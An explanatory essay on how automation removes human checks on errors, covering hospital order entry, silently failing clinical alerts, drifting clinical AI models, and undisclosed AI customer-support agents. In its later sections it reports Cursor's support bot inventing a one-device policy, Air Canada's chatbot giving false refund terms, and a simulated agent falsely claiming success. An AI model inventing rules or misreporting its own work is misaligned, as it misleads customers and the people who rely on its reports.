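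*Medication errors* (Shulman, Singer and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar pattern in a London intensive care unit. Errors fell from 6.7% of handwritten prescriptions to 4.8% of typed ones, mainly because the computer would not accept an order with key details missing. But the three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient all occurred with computerised prescribing. In one, a doctor using a drop-down menu ordered 7 mg per kilogram of diamorphine instead of 7 mg, which could have meant a 70-fold overdose. This was the same kind of mistake as the one at UCSF, but in London a pharmacist or nurse caught it in time, as they did the other two.

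Three errors are too few to show that computers cause worse ones. The unit's pharmacist reviewed 2,429 typed prescriptions and 1,036 handwritten ones. If both methods were equally dangerous, all three errors would be in typed prescriptions about a third of the time.

A nurse who might question a strange order is unlikely to question one that never arrives. In one London case, a doctor ordered a first large dose of phenytoin, which controls seizures, but did not complete a step that activated the order. The computer never prompted the nurse to give the drug, and the patient's seizures lasted longer.

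### What nurses catch now

Nurses still catch many errors in typed orders, though mostly obvious ones. Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, watched nurses at a Korean hospital that had used computerised ordering since 1996. The 534 prescriptions they reviewed contained 360 errors, and nurses handled about 94% of these according to the unit's protocol. Nearly all the errors were omissions. In 261 cases the doctor had not stated how to give the drug, and a nurse who knew the ward's routine could supply the missing instruction.

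The nurses did much worse when a dose was present but unclear. Eight of 13 such prescriptions led to overdoses of the diuretic furosemide, and the observers saw no nurse check with a doctor. The headline figure also slightly overstates how well the nurses did, because following the protocol produced ten wrong administrations. The nurses knew researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

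When a nurse correctly gave a drug that a doctor had ordered wrongly, the chart repeated the doctor's error in about 60% of cases. A manager who read only those charts would not know that the nurse had caught an error, and might see little reason to keep her in the process.

Comparing a drug with the order helps only when the order is right. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* examined reported chemotherapy errors and found that all 25 errors doctors made while prescribing or transcribing reached the patient, including 18 doses that were too high. Nurses did stop some infusions that pharmacies had prepared wrongly, because the bag could differ from the order. Reported errors are a biased sample, but the UCSF barcode check also failed because the order was wrong.

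### Has anyone measured the lost catches?

A proper test would need an independent count of all errors before and after computerised ordering began, and a record of who caught each one and whether catching it was that person's job. None of these studies did that. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), by Bates and colleagues, came fairly close by counting serious errors that nobody intercepted before they reached the patient. These roughly halved after computerised ordering began. This is good evidence that patients benefited on balance, but it does not show whether colleagues caught a larger or smaller share of the errors that remained.

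Russell, Triscari and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies*, studied the removal of a single human step. Doctors at an American children's hospital typed their orders into one system, and pharmacists had to print and retype them into another. In 2008 the hospital linked the two systems. The researchers compared what doctors had ordered with what bedside pumps were delivering. For drugs, the two differed in 24% of observations before the link and 18% after, a fall that was not quite statistically significant.

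Wrong doses went from 10 of 296 observations to 17 of 303, which could easily be chance. The intensive care unit had also moved and grown from 30 beds to 72. More importantly, a mistaken order that reached the pump unaltered would have counted as agreement. A pharmacist retyping that order might have questioned it, but this method could not have detected the loss of that check.

In the Iranian study *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, doctors entered their own orders for newborns during one period, and nurses entered the doctors' orders during another, which kept a second person in the process. Software warnings led staff to intercept errors at a rate of 4.5% when doctors entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did. Nurses may find it easier to question a dose they did not choose, especially when a warning supports their concern. But the two periods involved different babies, only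 158 in all, so the result only suggests that the warnings work better when a second person reads the order.

By 2026 researchers could count some caught errors automatically. Spector and colleagues searched the logs of a large health system for orders that a clinician withdrew within 30 minutes. In 2018 clinicians withdrew 385,965 of 21.4 million orders this way, or 1.8%. They quickly replaced about 29% of the withdrawn orders with a version that changed one detail, often the dose. In one set of telephone interviews about changed frequencies, 130 of 151 such replacements had corrected real errors.

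The method counts only errors that the same clinician corrected. A nurse's question may have prompted some of those corrections, but the log would look the same if the clinician had spotted the mistake alone. Spector and colleagues suggest that future work could include orders that one clinician places and another cancels, as when a senior doctor corrects an intern. That would show errors caught by colleagues with the authority to cancel an order, but not those caught by a clerk, nurse or patient who only asked a question.

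Meanwhile, software has begun to handle more of the pharmacist's reasoning. In *Dear Abby PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?*, an advice column from the University of Utah's pharmacy college, Atherton (2026) answers a pharmacist who had started clicking through an AI system's alerts without reading the full reasons because the system had so often been right. It had recently missed something. The pharmacist's technicians had noticed the change before the miss, and one had joked that their boss was now "the AI's yes-man." Order logs would not contain what the technicians noticed, though a letter to an advice column is only an illustration.

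## Who notices when a hospital's alerts fail?

The pharmacist who stopped reading an AI system's reasons was relying partly on software to notice errors. Hospitals do this on a large scale with clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about a patient. If a reminder appears when a doctor opens a patient's chart, she does not have to remember that the patient is due for a blood test. If the reminder stops working, she has to remember on her own again, and there is usually no sign of the change.

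The doctors and nurses who receive alerts don't write or maintain the rules that produce them, but they can report an alert that makes no sense.

### How a thyroid reminder went quiet

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted every patient on the drug to have a thyroid test once a year. Its outpatient record system suggested the test to the doctor if the patient had been taking amiodarone for at least a year and the record showed no thyroid test in the past year.

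The software recognised amiodarone by an internal code, 40. Wright, Hickman and colleagues explain in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) that the code changed to 7099 in November 2009 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their doctors still got reminders. The rule missed patients who started the drug later because they had the new code.

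For the first year this made no difference, because new patients were not yet due for a reminder. Then the number of reminders slowly fell as old patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. Over the whole period the software produced 23,519 reminders, about 29% fewer than the 33,293 the researchers would have expected.

Adam Wright, one of the researchers, found the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the system for a comparison of vendors' products and had picked this reminder as his example, but it did not appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

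### Four malfunctions at one hospital

The team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared, and investigated three more malfunctions. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by projecting how many would normally have appeared, allowing for weekends and gradual growth.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Effect | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
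| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | About 39 months | 9,774 missing | A researcher giving a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers studying the graphs, after it had ended |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra | Many users, immediately |
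| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users, almost immediately |

These figures overstate the number of patients affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

The stray conditions in the lead rule were for the child's sex and smoking status, and neither had a value to match. Whoever added them had probably meant to edit a different rule. The software treated them as false, so the reminder never appeared, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone later removed the conditions, for unknown reasons. A doctor may have complained, but if so, the correction still took more than two years. The hospital's change log had no entry for either edit and its automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to trace them.

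The extra alerts were hard to miss. After the upgrade, alerts in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy recommended mammograms and cervical smears. In the other case, the classification service restarted and stopped classifying any drug as anti-clotting. The software therefore advised doctors to prescribe an anti-clotting drug to every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking aspirin. Users complained almost at once, but the technical teams needed weeks to find the cause.

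### Do people report unwanted alerts sooner than missing ones?

In Boston, the two malfunctions that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks, after users complained. The two that removed alerts lasted more than two years, and the researchers found no user reports of either. Four cases are very few, though, and users may have noticed the extra alerts partly because they appeared suddenly. The upgrade roughly tripled the total number of reminders, while the thyroid reminders dwindled over years.

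*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a later collection of cases by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes a hospital that sent each scan order to an outside service, which judged whether the scan was appropriate. The connection failed, and alerts dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero. Nobody complained in four days, and an automated monitor found the fault. Because the loss was sudden and total, it is hard to argue that staff stayed silent because the change was too small to notice.

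A missing alert is probably harder to notice than a wrong one because staff have to know that it was due. Any doctor who sees a mammogram recommended for a baby boy can tell that something is wrong. But a doctor who remembers that a patient needs a thyroid test will probably just order it and not think about the missing reminder. Staff who already see too many alerts may also be glad of fewer.

A coding change can silence an alert or trigger unneeded ones, depending on which of the rule's conditions it breaks. The thyroid rule issued a reminder when the software found amiodarone in the record but no recent thyroid test, so a new code for the drug silenced it. If the laboratory had given the test a new code instead, doctors would have received reminders about patients they had tested the week before, and would probably have complained quickly. A hospital's chance of learning about a coding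 change therefore depends partly on which code changes, and not on how much harm the change does.

The later collection covers 68 malfunctions at 14 American healthcare organisations. Users reported 37 of them, and reviews of how often alerts appeared uncovered another 17. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Unwanted alerts may not be the more common fault, however. Wright and colleagues note that users are much more likely to report them than missing alerts, so a collection that relies heavily on users' reports will contain too few cases of missing alerts.

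Users can also complain more easily about an alert they see than about one that never appears, because the software often lets a doctor type a reason when she overrides an alert. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software confused different forms of the same drug. In three of them, users' override comments exposed the mistake. One alert recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, which transplant patients take by mouth or by injection, and a user objected that "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

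One of the missing alerts in the same collection was found in a much less dependable way. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and a nasal spray of the same drug, approved in 2021, treats dry eyes. One organisation's software counted the spray as a smoking treatment, so it stopped suggesting one for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check his organisation's drug lists.

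### A survey of the people in charge

To find out whether Boston was unusual, the 2016 study also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Nineteen reported at least one a year, and 11 of those reported four or more.

| How they had found malfunctions | Officers (of 29) |
| --- | --- |
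| Reports from users | 24 |
| Noticed while using the system themselves | 14 |
| Ongoing testing of the system | 9 |
| Reviewing reports on the alerts' performance | 6 |

Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would stop or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

The researchers sent the survey to a professional mailing list, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so the true proportions could be lower. But officers could report only the malfunctions that somebody had found, which also makes users look better at detecting malfunctions than they are. If half of all malfunctions were never discovered, users could account for most of the known cases while catching fewer than half of the total.

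Users' reports also did not always reach the right people. In Boston, Wright and colleagues were surprised to learn that users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### Finding silent alerts by counting

A hospital can look for silent failures without relying on users by counting how often each alert appears. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, did this for 226 rules at a university hospital in Oregon, using up to five years of data. One researcher reviewed a graph for every rule and found 21 with suspicious patterns. The team confirmed that four were malfunctions and eight reflected legitimate changes, but could not classify the other nine, partly because the system overwrote old versions of the rules. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts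 had noticed any of the malfunctions.

Three had silenced an alert or nearly so:

- An alert about a blood thinner depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance put the real drug on the list, doctors began choosing that, and the alert fell from between 60 and 100 appearances a month to fewer than 10.
- A reminder to vaccinate patients against flu before they went home had to be switched on by hand each autumn. In two separate years the analyst who normally did so was on leave.
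- An alert asked staff in a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which they need to calculate doses of chemotherapy. It stopped when the clinic's entry in the scheduling system became inactive.

The fourth is an exception to the pattern in Boston. A reminder about anti-clotting drugs appeared about 200 times a month until somebody edited the rule. The edit should have reduced that number, but it at least doubled the same day, and nobody could explain why. The increase was only about seven reminders a day across the whole hospital, and advice to consider such a drug for a heart patient looks plausible. People seem to report unwanted alerts quickly when they are numerous or absurd, and may overlook a modest number of plausible ones.

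The team also tested a statistical method, the control chart, that could do some of this work automatically. It separates ordinary variation from a real change. Suppose an alert appears 100 times a month on average. If appearances are independent, chance alone produces a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, here 10. The researchers applied four tests, and each of these invented sequences would trigger one of them:

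| Test | Monthly counts that trigger it |
| --- | --- |
| One month more than three standard deviations from the average | 64 |
| Two of three months more than two standard deviations away, on the same side | 78, 91, 76 |
| Eight months in a row on the same side of the average | 97, 92, 95, 99, 90, 96, 94, 98 |
| Six months of steady rise or fall | 108, 105, 101, 98, 95, 93 |

The first test detects an alert that stops completely. The others can detect partial losses, but slowly. If a coding change stopped an alert from firing one time in ten, its monthly average would fall from 100 to 90, and its count would drop below 70 in only about one month in 80. A run of eight months below 100 would take an average of about 19 months to appear. Runs of eight months above or below 100 also occur by chance, about once in 21 years for any one alert, so a hospital with 200 alerts would have to investigate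 nine or ten false alarms a year from this test alone.

In Oregon the charts could be used for only 154 of the 226 rules. The method needs a stable history, which the seasonal flu reminder lacked. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 patterns that the researcher had judged suspicious, but also 44 rules he had considered normal. The 18 out of 19 measures agreement with his judgement, so it doesn't mean the charts would find 95% of malfunctions. He may have missed some himself, since the team did not investigate every rule.

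Some monitoring programmes look mainly for needless alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system. The researchers ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them between January and June 2023, and showed the top ones to a panel of more than 30 experts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

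One alert, which warned that a patient was not in the correct isolation for an infection, had risen sharply in April. The panel was unfamiliar with the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews suggested that it had risen because the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and that nurses at the worst-affected site thought isolation checks were the infection-control team's job. Ranking alerts by overrides was a quick way to find those that waste people's time. The researchers also looked for sharp increases and decreases, but only among the most frequent alerts. A reminder that had stopped firing before January would have had no overrides, so it would not have ranked near the top.

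### Patients who found a drug they had never taken

Decision support can also contribute to an error when it works as designed. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, with an order for a suitable drug already ticked. The doctor had to accept, postpone or override it before continuing. Over a year it appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 60% of the time.

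Doctors later cancelled eight of the signed drug orders and gave "error" as the reason. In four of the eight, the patient had told the doctor about the mistake. One patient read a visit summary and wrote that it listed losartan, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken. The doctor replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding and removed the drug.

This patient had two advantages over Pablo Garcia, the boy who swallowed 39 tablets because a nurse gave them to him. The patient could study a clear summary without anyone waiting, and needed no medical training to know which drugs were familiar. The doctor also acted on the patient's message.

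The researchers could count only orders that somebody had recognised as mistakes, so we can't infer from the four out of eight what share of all errors patients catch. Another patient might have taken the drug without anyone noticing the error. The alert also did some good. In the same trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of the others, and blood pressure fell more in the alert group.

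A missing reminder is much harder for patients to notice. A visit summary may list a drug that the doctor ordered by mistake, but it does not normally list a thyroid test that nobody thought to order.

### AI systems that fade instead of stopping

A broken rule stops producing alerts, so counting alerts can reveal the failure. Many newer systems instead use a statistical model to calculate a risk score, and they may keep producing plausible scores after their data have deteriorated.

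*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of failure from one system, an AI model that an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, used to warn of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians complained that it raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. Logs covering 212 patients showed that 16.5% of alarms came within the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, and the unit stopped sending doctors those alarms.

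The logs also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had reported. In records from patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the predicted risk averaged 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, so the model had apparently learned to treat the absence of a recent test as a sign that the patient was well. A clinician could easily take the falling score as a sign of improvement. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because the developers had excluded periods when important measurements were missing.

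The fault might also sustain itself. Clinicians ordered a new laboratory test within four hours after 74% of circulation alarms, compared with 60% in other periods. The patients' condition could explain both the alarms and the tests. But if alarms do prompt tests, a falsely low score would lead to fewer new tests, and the data would become even older.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody changed the models during that time, but their calibration declined. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should become ill. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the systems started between 0.99 and 1.03 and fell to between 0.69 and 0.89. Values below 1 mean the predictions are more extreme than the outcomes justify.

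A common performance measure would have hidden much of this at first. It is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a patient who becomes ill than to one who does not. For the system that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that chance fell only from 80% to 79% in the first six months, while calibration fell from 0.99 to 0.86.

In all four systems, calibration was worse when more of the expected data were missing. Two of the systems recorded how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode their output, and these rates had no clear link with the decline in calibration. Clinicians may not have noticed the decline, although some could have become more sceptical without overriding more often.

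Software can count missing data as soon as the model runs, whereas confirming a diagnosis may take weeks. Many hospitals lack such checks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of the field, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for gradual changes of this kind.

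## Do customers and support staff catch errors when a machine answers unannounced?

Doctors know that software produces their alerts, so they suspect the software when an alert recommends a mammogram for a baby boy. A customer who emails a company may not know whether a person or a program wrote the reply. If the reply is wrong, she may take it for the company's real position and never consider a malfunction.

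A company that replaces support workers with an AI system without announcing it also removes people who might have caught errors. Support workers have to answer customers but usually have no duty to check the company's products or rules, so they act as bystanders when they notice errors in either.

### What support workers can notice

A single call about an unexpected logout may seem like one customer's problem, but a support worker who takes ten in a morning may suspect a fault and tell an engineer. Having to defend a policy to customers may also make her realise that it is wrong, and she may notice that a colleague is telling people something different.

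Customers and support staff plausibly catch errors when a machine answers unannounced, but there is little evidence of how often. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies customer service at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its figures work out at roughly 45 chats per worker per day. At that rate, a fault behind one chat in ten would reach each worker four or five times a day, which is hard to miss. A fault behind one chat in a thousand would reach each worker about once a month, and workers would see a pattern only if they compared notes.

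The Taobao workers were remote gig workers who handled inquiries individually and were paid per chat. They probably had few chances to compare notes, and stopping to report a fault would have cost them money. Informal error-catching may therefore have been weak even before Taobao introduced AI.

Software could do better, because a program can count similar complaints across thousands of chats, but somebody has to set up that count. An AI agent that treats each chat separately can explain away the same fault a thousand times without anyone learning that it is widespread.

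The same applies to internal help desks. In December 2025 Michael Truell, chief executive of the company that makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, said its AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). If support staff handle only the remaining fifth, they may rarely see a common fault that the software keeps working around one ticket at a time.

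### "Sam" and the one-device rule

In April 2025, Cursor kept logging out programmers who used it on more than one computer. One of them wrote to customer support, and a chatbot called "Sam" replied that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). Cursor had no such policy. The bot gave several customers the same false information, according to a New York Times report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

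The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where others called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. Three hours later the company answered in the thread that customers could use several machines and that an AI support bot had written the original reply. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Truell himself acknowledged the error on Reddit and apologised.

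The customers made the error public, but most of them do not seem to have recognised it. According to eWeek, they accepted the policy at face value. They criticised it as a bad rule, and someone at the company who knew the actual rules had to identify it as false.

Posting the reply in public was important because a support email, like a data-link message, reaches only one recipient. Reddit worked like a shared radio frequency, since other customers and the company could all see what Sam had written. If the customer had only argued with Sam, the bot might have kept defending the rule. The company also had a strong reason to respond quickly, because people were cancelling publicly.

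Comparing notes helped customers more with the fault behind the logouts. In an undated thread on Cursor's own forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, one user wrote that the trouble had begun about a week earlier, and others replied that they had it too. One of them eventually blamed versions 0.48.8 and 0.48.9 of the program, in which a single login seemed to open more than ten sessions and make earlier ones expire. Version 0.48.7 opened only one. The user was later less sure about 0.48.8. Customers were able to catch this fault because they could compare a version that worked with one that did not.

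Customers had no clear standard against which to check the policy. One reply in the thread told users not to run Cursor on several devices at once, and some took this for a new rule. Another reply in the *Auto logout* thread, apparently from the company, confirmed that customers could use only one machine at a time, but said the logouts were an unintended side effect of recent changes. In a separate thread, *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, a customer learned that they could use a second computer within a limit on simultaneous logins. When the customer asked for a clear statement of this on the pricing page, the answer was that it probably was not "explicitly written anywhere".

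Anyone who doubted Sam therefore had no published rule to check, and the invented rule was close enough to the real one to be believable. Asking other customers what Sam had told them might have made the invented rule seem more credible. A policy that three support workers describe separately probably exists, but three matching replies from one bot may all repeat the same mistake.

### What hiding the bot changed

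Some customers took Sam for a person. Someone who thinks an employee has explained a policy has little reason to ask whether the policy exists, and can only accept it, argue or leave. If the email had been labeled as AI-written, customers might have considered that the AI had made the policy up. In a post that Goldman quotes, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the mess on Cursor's failure to tell users that Sam was a bot.

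She may be right, but nobody sent a second group of customers the same reply labelled as coming from a machine. People also believe chatbots that do not pretend to be human. Fisher recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who was flying because of a bereavement. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a refund later, so he paid over $1,600 when the bereavement fare was about $760. Fisher's account does not suggest that the airline disguised the chatbot as a person. Moffatt, like Cursor's customers, had asked because he did not know the rule.

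Customers can also work out that they are dealing with a machine. Melanie Warrick, who runs a healthcare startup, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned reply several times about an error that never went away. She judged the reply "likely AI-generated" and stopped using the feature because chasing a fix was too disruptive. A customer who notices a problem but gives up on getting it fixed stops giving the company evidence of it.

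Cursor has since begun labelling its AI replies, according to eWeek. If the AI invents another rule, the label should make it easier for customers to doubt it, but they would still need somewhere to look up the real rule.

### Experiments on telling customers

Several experiments have tested what customers do when a company tells them they are dealing with a machine. These experiments measured sales, customer retention and how people write to a chatbot, but not whether customers caught errors.

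In the best-known study, *Machines vs. Humans* by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told were also curter with the chatbot and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

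The result explains why a company might want to hide a bot. It also shows that a label changes how people listen, which is a necessary step towards catching more errors, but customers here became wary of a bot that was doing its job well. Sales figures don't show whether people doubt everything a bot says or only its mistakes. Curt customers may catch fewer mistakes, since they end the conversation before hearing much. Attitudes to talking machines have probably changed since 2019.

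Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *Trust Me, I'm a Bot*, ran two experiments on whether customers would stay with a company. When the service mattered a great deal to customers, telling them they were dealing with a chatbot reduced their trust, which made them less likely to stay. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, however, disclosure made them more likely to stay, perhaps because they forgave a machine for a failure they would have held against a person. This could help or hurt error reporting, since customers who stay can report the fault but may not think it worth reporting if they expect little of a bot.

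*More Than a Bot?* by Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite disclosure, in which a company tells customers that people are working behind its chatbot. The research, which included a field experiment, found that customers who were told this wrote to the chatbot more as they would to a person. The software handled that style less well and passed more requests to employees. The researchers treat this as extra workload. It would also give employees more chances to notice errors, but the research did not test whether they did.

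To measure error-catching, a researcher would have to plant wrong answers and count how many customers questioned them with and without a label disclosing the machine. Some laws now require disclosure regardless of its effect on sales.

### Alibaba's experiment with AI and human supervisors

Wang and colleagues studied real failures on a much larger scale. Taobao's customers first met a simple rule-based chatbot, and human workers handled whatever it could not resolve. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI agent that could take over some of the workers' standardised chats. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024, including two weeks before the agent started. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of all chats were eligible.

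Two programs monitored each of the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests the agent could not handle. Either could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it. The worker could also step in unprompted. Supervision was therefore formal monitoring, but a worker handling about three chats at once could not follow every line.

On eligible chats, the agent cut the average duration by about 15% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts, in which a customer returned within seven days about the same issue, rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the results by the hour instead of the day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. Their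 conclusion that the agent had limited effects on repeat contacts is reasonable, but the agent may have modestly increased unresolved problems.

The workers' other chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had less to handle and switched away from these customers less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no significant change in quality.

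The averages hide large differences between chats that went well and chats that went wrong. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
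| A program detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower | 0.52 lower |
| A program detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |

The durations here differ from those in the paper, which reports log-scale coefficients as percentages and so gives 64.6% and 40.8% for the largest changes. The fall in repeat contacts when workers stepped in first was borderline statistically significant.

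Workers did quite well when they took over after a technical failure. They took longer than if they had handled the chat from the start, but the customers were no less satisfied and no more likely to return. Takeovers went much worse after customers had grown angry. In those chats, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the others, and made less effort to find out what was wrong or propose a solution. They expressed about as much empathy in both cases.

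Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations they thought were beyond repair. The program tended to detect anger late, whereas workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so much earlier. Pay may also have mattered. On other chats, workers' pay depended partly on quality, but on eligible ones it seems to have depended only on volume, so workers earned nothing extra for a long apology to an angry customer. But the same was true of chats with technical failures, so pay alone cannot explain why workers tried harder with those.

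The table probably overstates how much harm the agent did in the angriest chats. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the topic and the mood of the customer's first message. The program later flagged every agent chat in the last row, while many of the matched human chats presumably went smoothly. Some of the customers in the flagged chats would have become just as angry with a person. The overall fall of 0.41 points does not have this problem, because it comes from comparing workers whom Alibaba assigned at random.

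About two-thirds of that fall in ratings came from chats that nobody escalated, not from angry customers. This estimate weights each row's change in rating by its share of chats, which gives a total of about 0.45 points, close to the overall figure. Customers in the unescalated chats rated the agent lower but returned no more often than customers who had dealt with a person. Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated.

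### Did Taobao's customers know?

Wang and colleagues do not say whether Alibaba told customers that an AI was answering, but their description of the system suggests that it may not have. They write that chats may need to be transferred because failed attempts by the agent may raise doubts about the "identity or competence of the service provider". Customers would have little reason to doubt the provider's identity if the AI had been clearly labelled. They had also just used a chatbot that normally passed unresolved cases to people, so they could reasonably have assumed that a person came next. In a sample transcript, the worker takes over from the agent partway through with no introduction, and both address the customer as "Dear".

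This suggests, but does not prove, that the handovers were close to seamless, because the chat window may have shown a label or notice that the transcript leaves out. Even if Alibaba did hide the agent, the experiment measured the effect of replacing a person with a supervised AI, not the effect of concealing the replacement, because no group of customers received the same service with a label. The lower ratings could reflect the agent's replies, customers' suspicions about them, or both.

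### Ratings and repeat contacts as error signals

Customers rated only 17% of the chats, but 43% of chats led to a repeat contact. Both figures cover all the chats in the study, and people handled most of them, so 43% is not the AI's failure rate. Still, ratings alone could miss much of the dissatisfaction. If customers who came back were as likely as anyone else to leave a rating, 357 of every 1,000 chats would lead to a repeat contact and have no rating. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because unhappy customers seem to rate more often. In the comparison that includes the angriest chats, 23% had a rating, against 15% to 17% in the other comparisons.

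Repeat contacts are therefore a richer source of warnings, but neither signal reliably identifies a wrong answer:

| What the customer received | Likely to return? | Likely rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong answer that she recognised | Yes, unless she gave up | Low |
| A wrong answer that she believed | No, unless it failed later | Could be high |
| A correct answer that she disliked | Perhaps | Low |
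| A correct answer, but she wanted an update | Yes | Anything |

The second row is the dangerous one because researchers and managers treat repeat contacts as a sign that a problem is unresolved. A customer who believed Sam, bought a second subscription and never wrote again would have counted as a success. Moffatt presumably discovered the chatbot's error only when he tried to claim the refund, and a flight can easily fall outside a seven-day window.

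A company that relies on these signals to detect wrong answers, or a change in the model that produces them, will mainly hear from customers who can tell that something is wrong. Fewer customers may be able to tell if the AI's replies are fluent and sound official. The remaining errors could then become harder to see even while the statistics stay steady, much as some errors did when hospitals replaced handwritten orders with typed ones.

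A repeat contact can still help catch an error, although no statistic records this benefit. A different worker can read the earlier conversation and question the first answer, as a doctor starting a shift might question a diagnosis. If the same AI answers both times, it may repeat its first answer.

### Passing on a summary

When an AI agent can't resolve a chat, the worker who takes over needs to know what has already happened. A full transcript preserves the customer's own words, but a worker with other chats open may not read it all. An AI-written summary is quicker to read and still spares the customer from starting again. But if the AI misunderstood the problem, its summary may repeat the mistake.

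The sample transcript from Taobao shows the kind of error-catching that could be lost. A customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent first asked about a closed transaction. After the customer explained and sent a screenshot, it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. When the worker took over, the customer was still asking where the money was. The worker checked an order number with the customer, who confirmed it and added that the price had been 653. The worker then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money.

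Suppose the agent had instead handed over a summary reading "Customer asked about a refund; refund verified as processed." That would fairly describe the agent's side of the chat but omit the missing 55. A worker who trusted it could easily have told the customer again that everything was in order. A summary could be worse if the agent had falsely claimed success, as Advani's simulated airline agent did, because the next worker would read the claim as an established fact.

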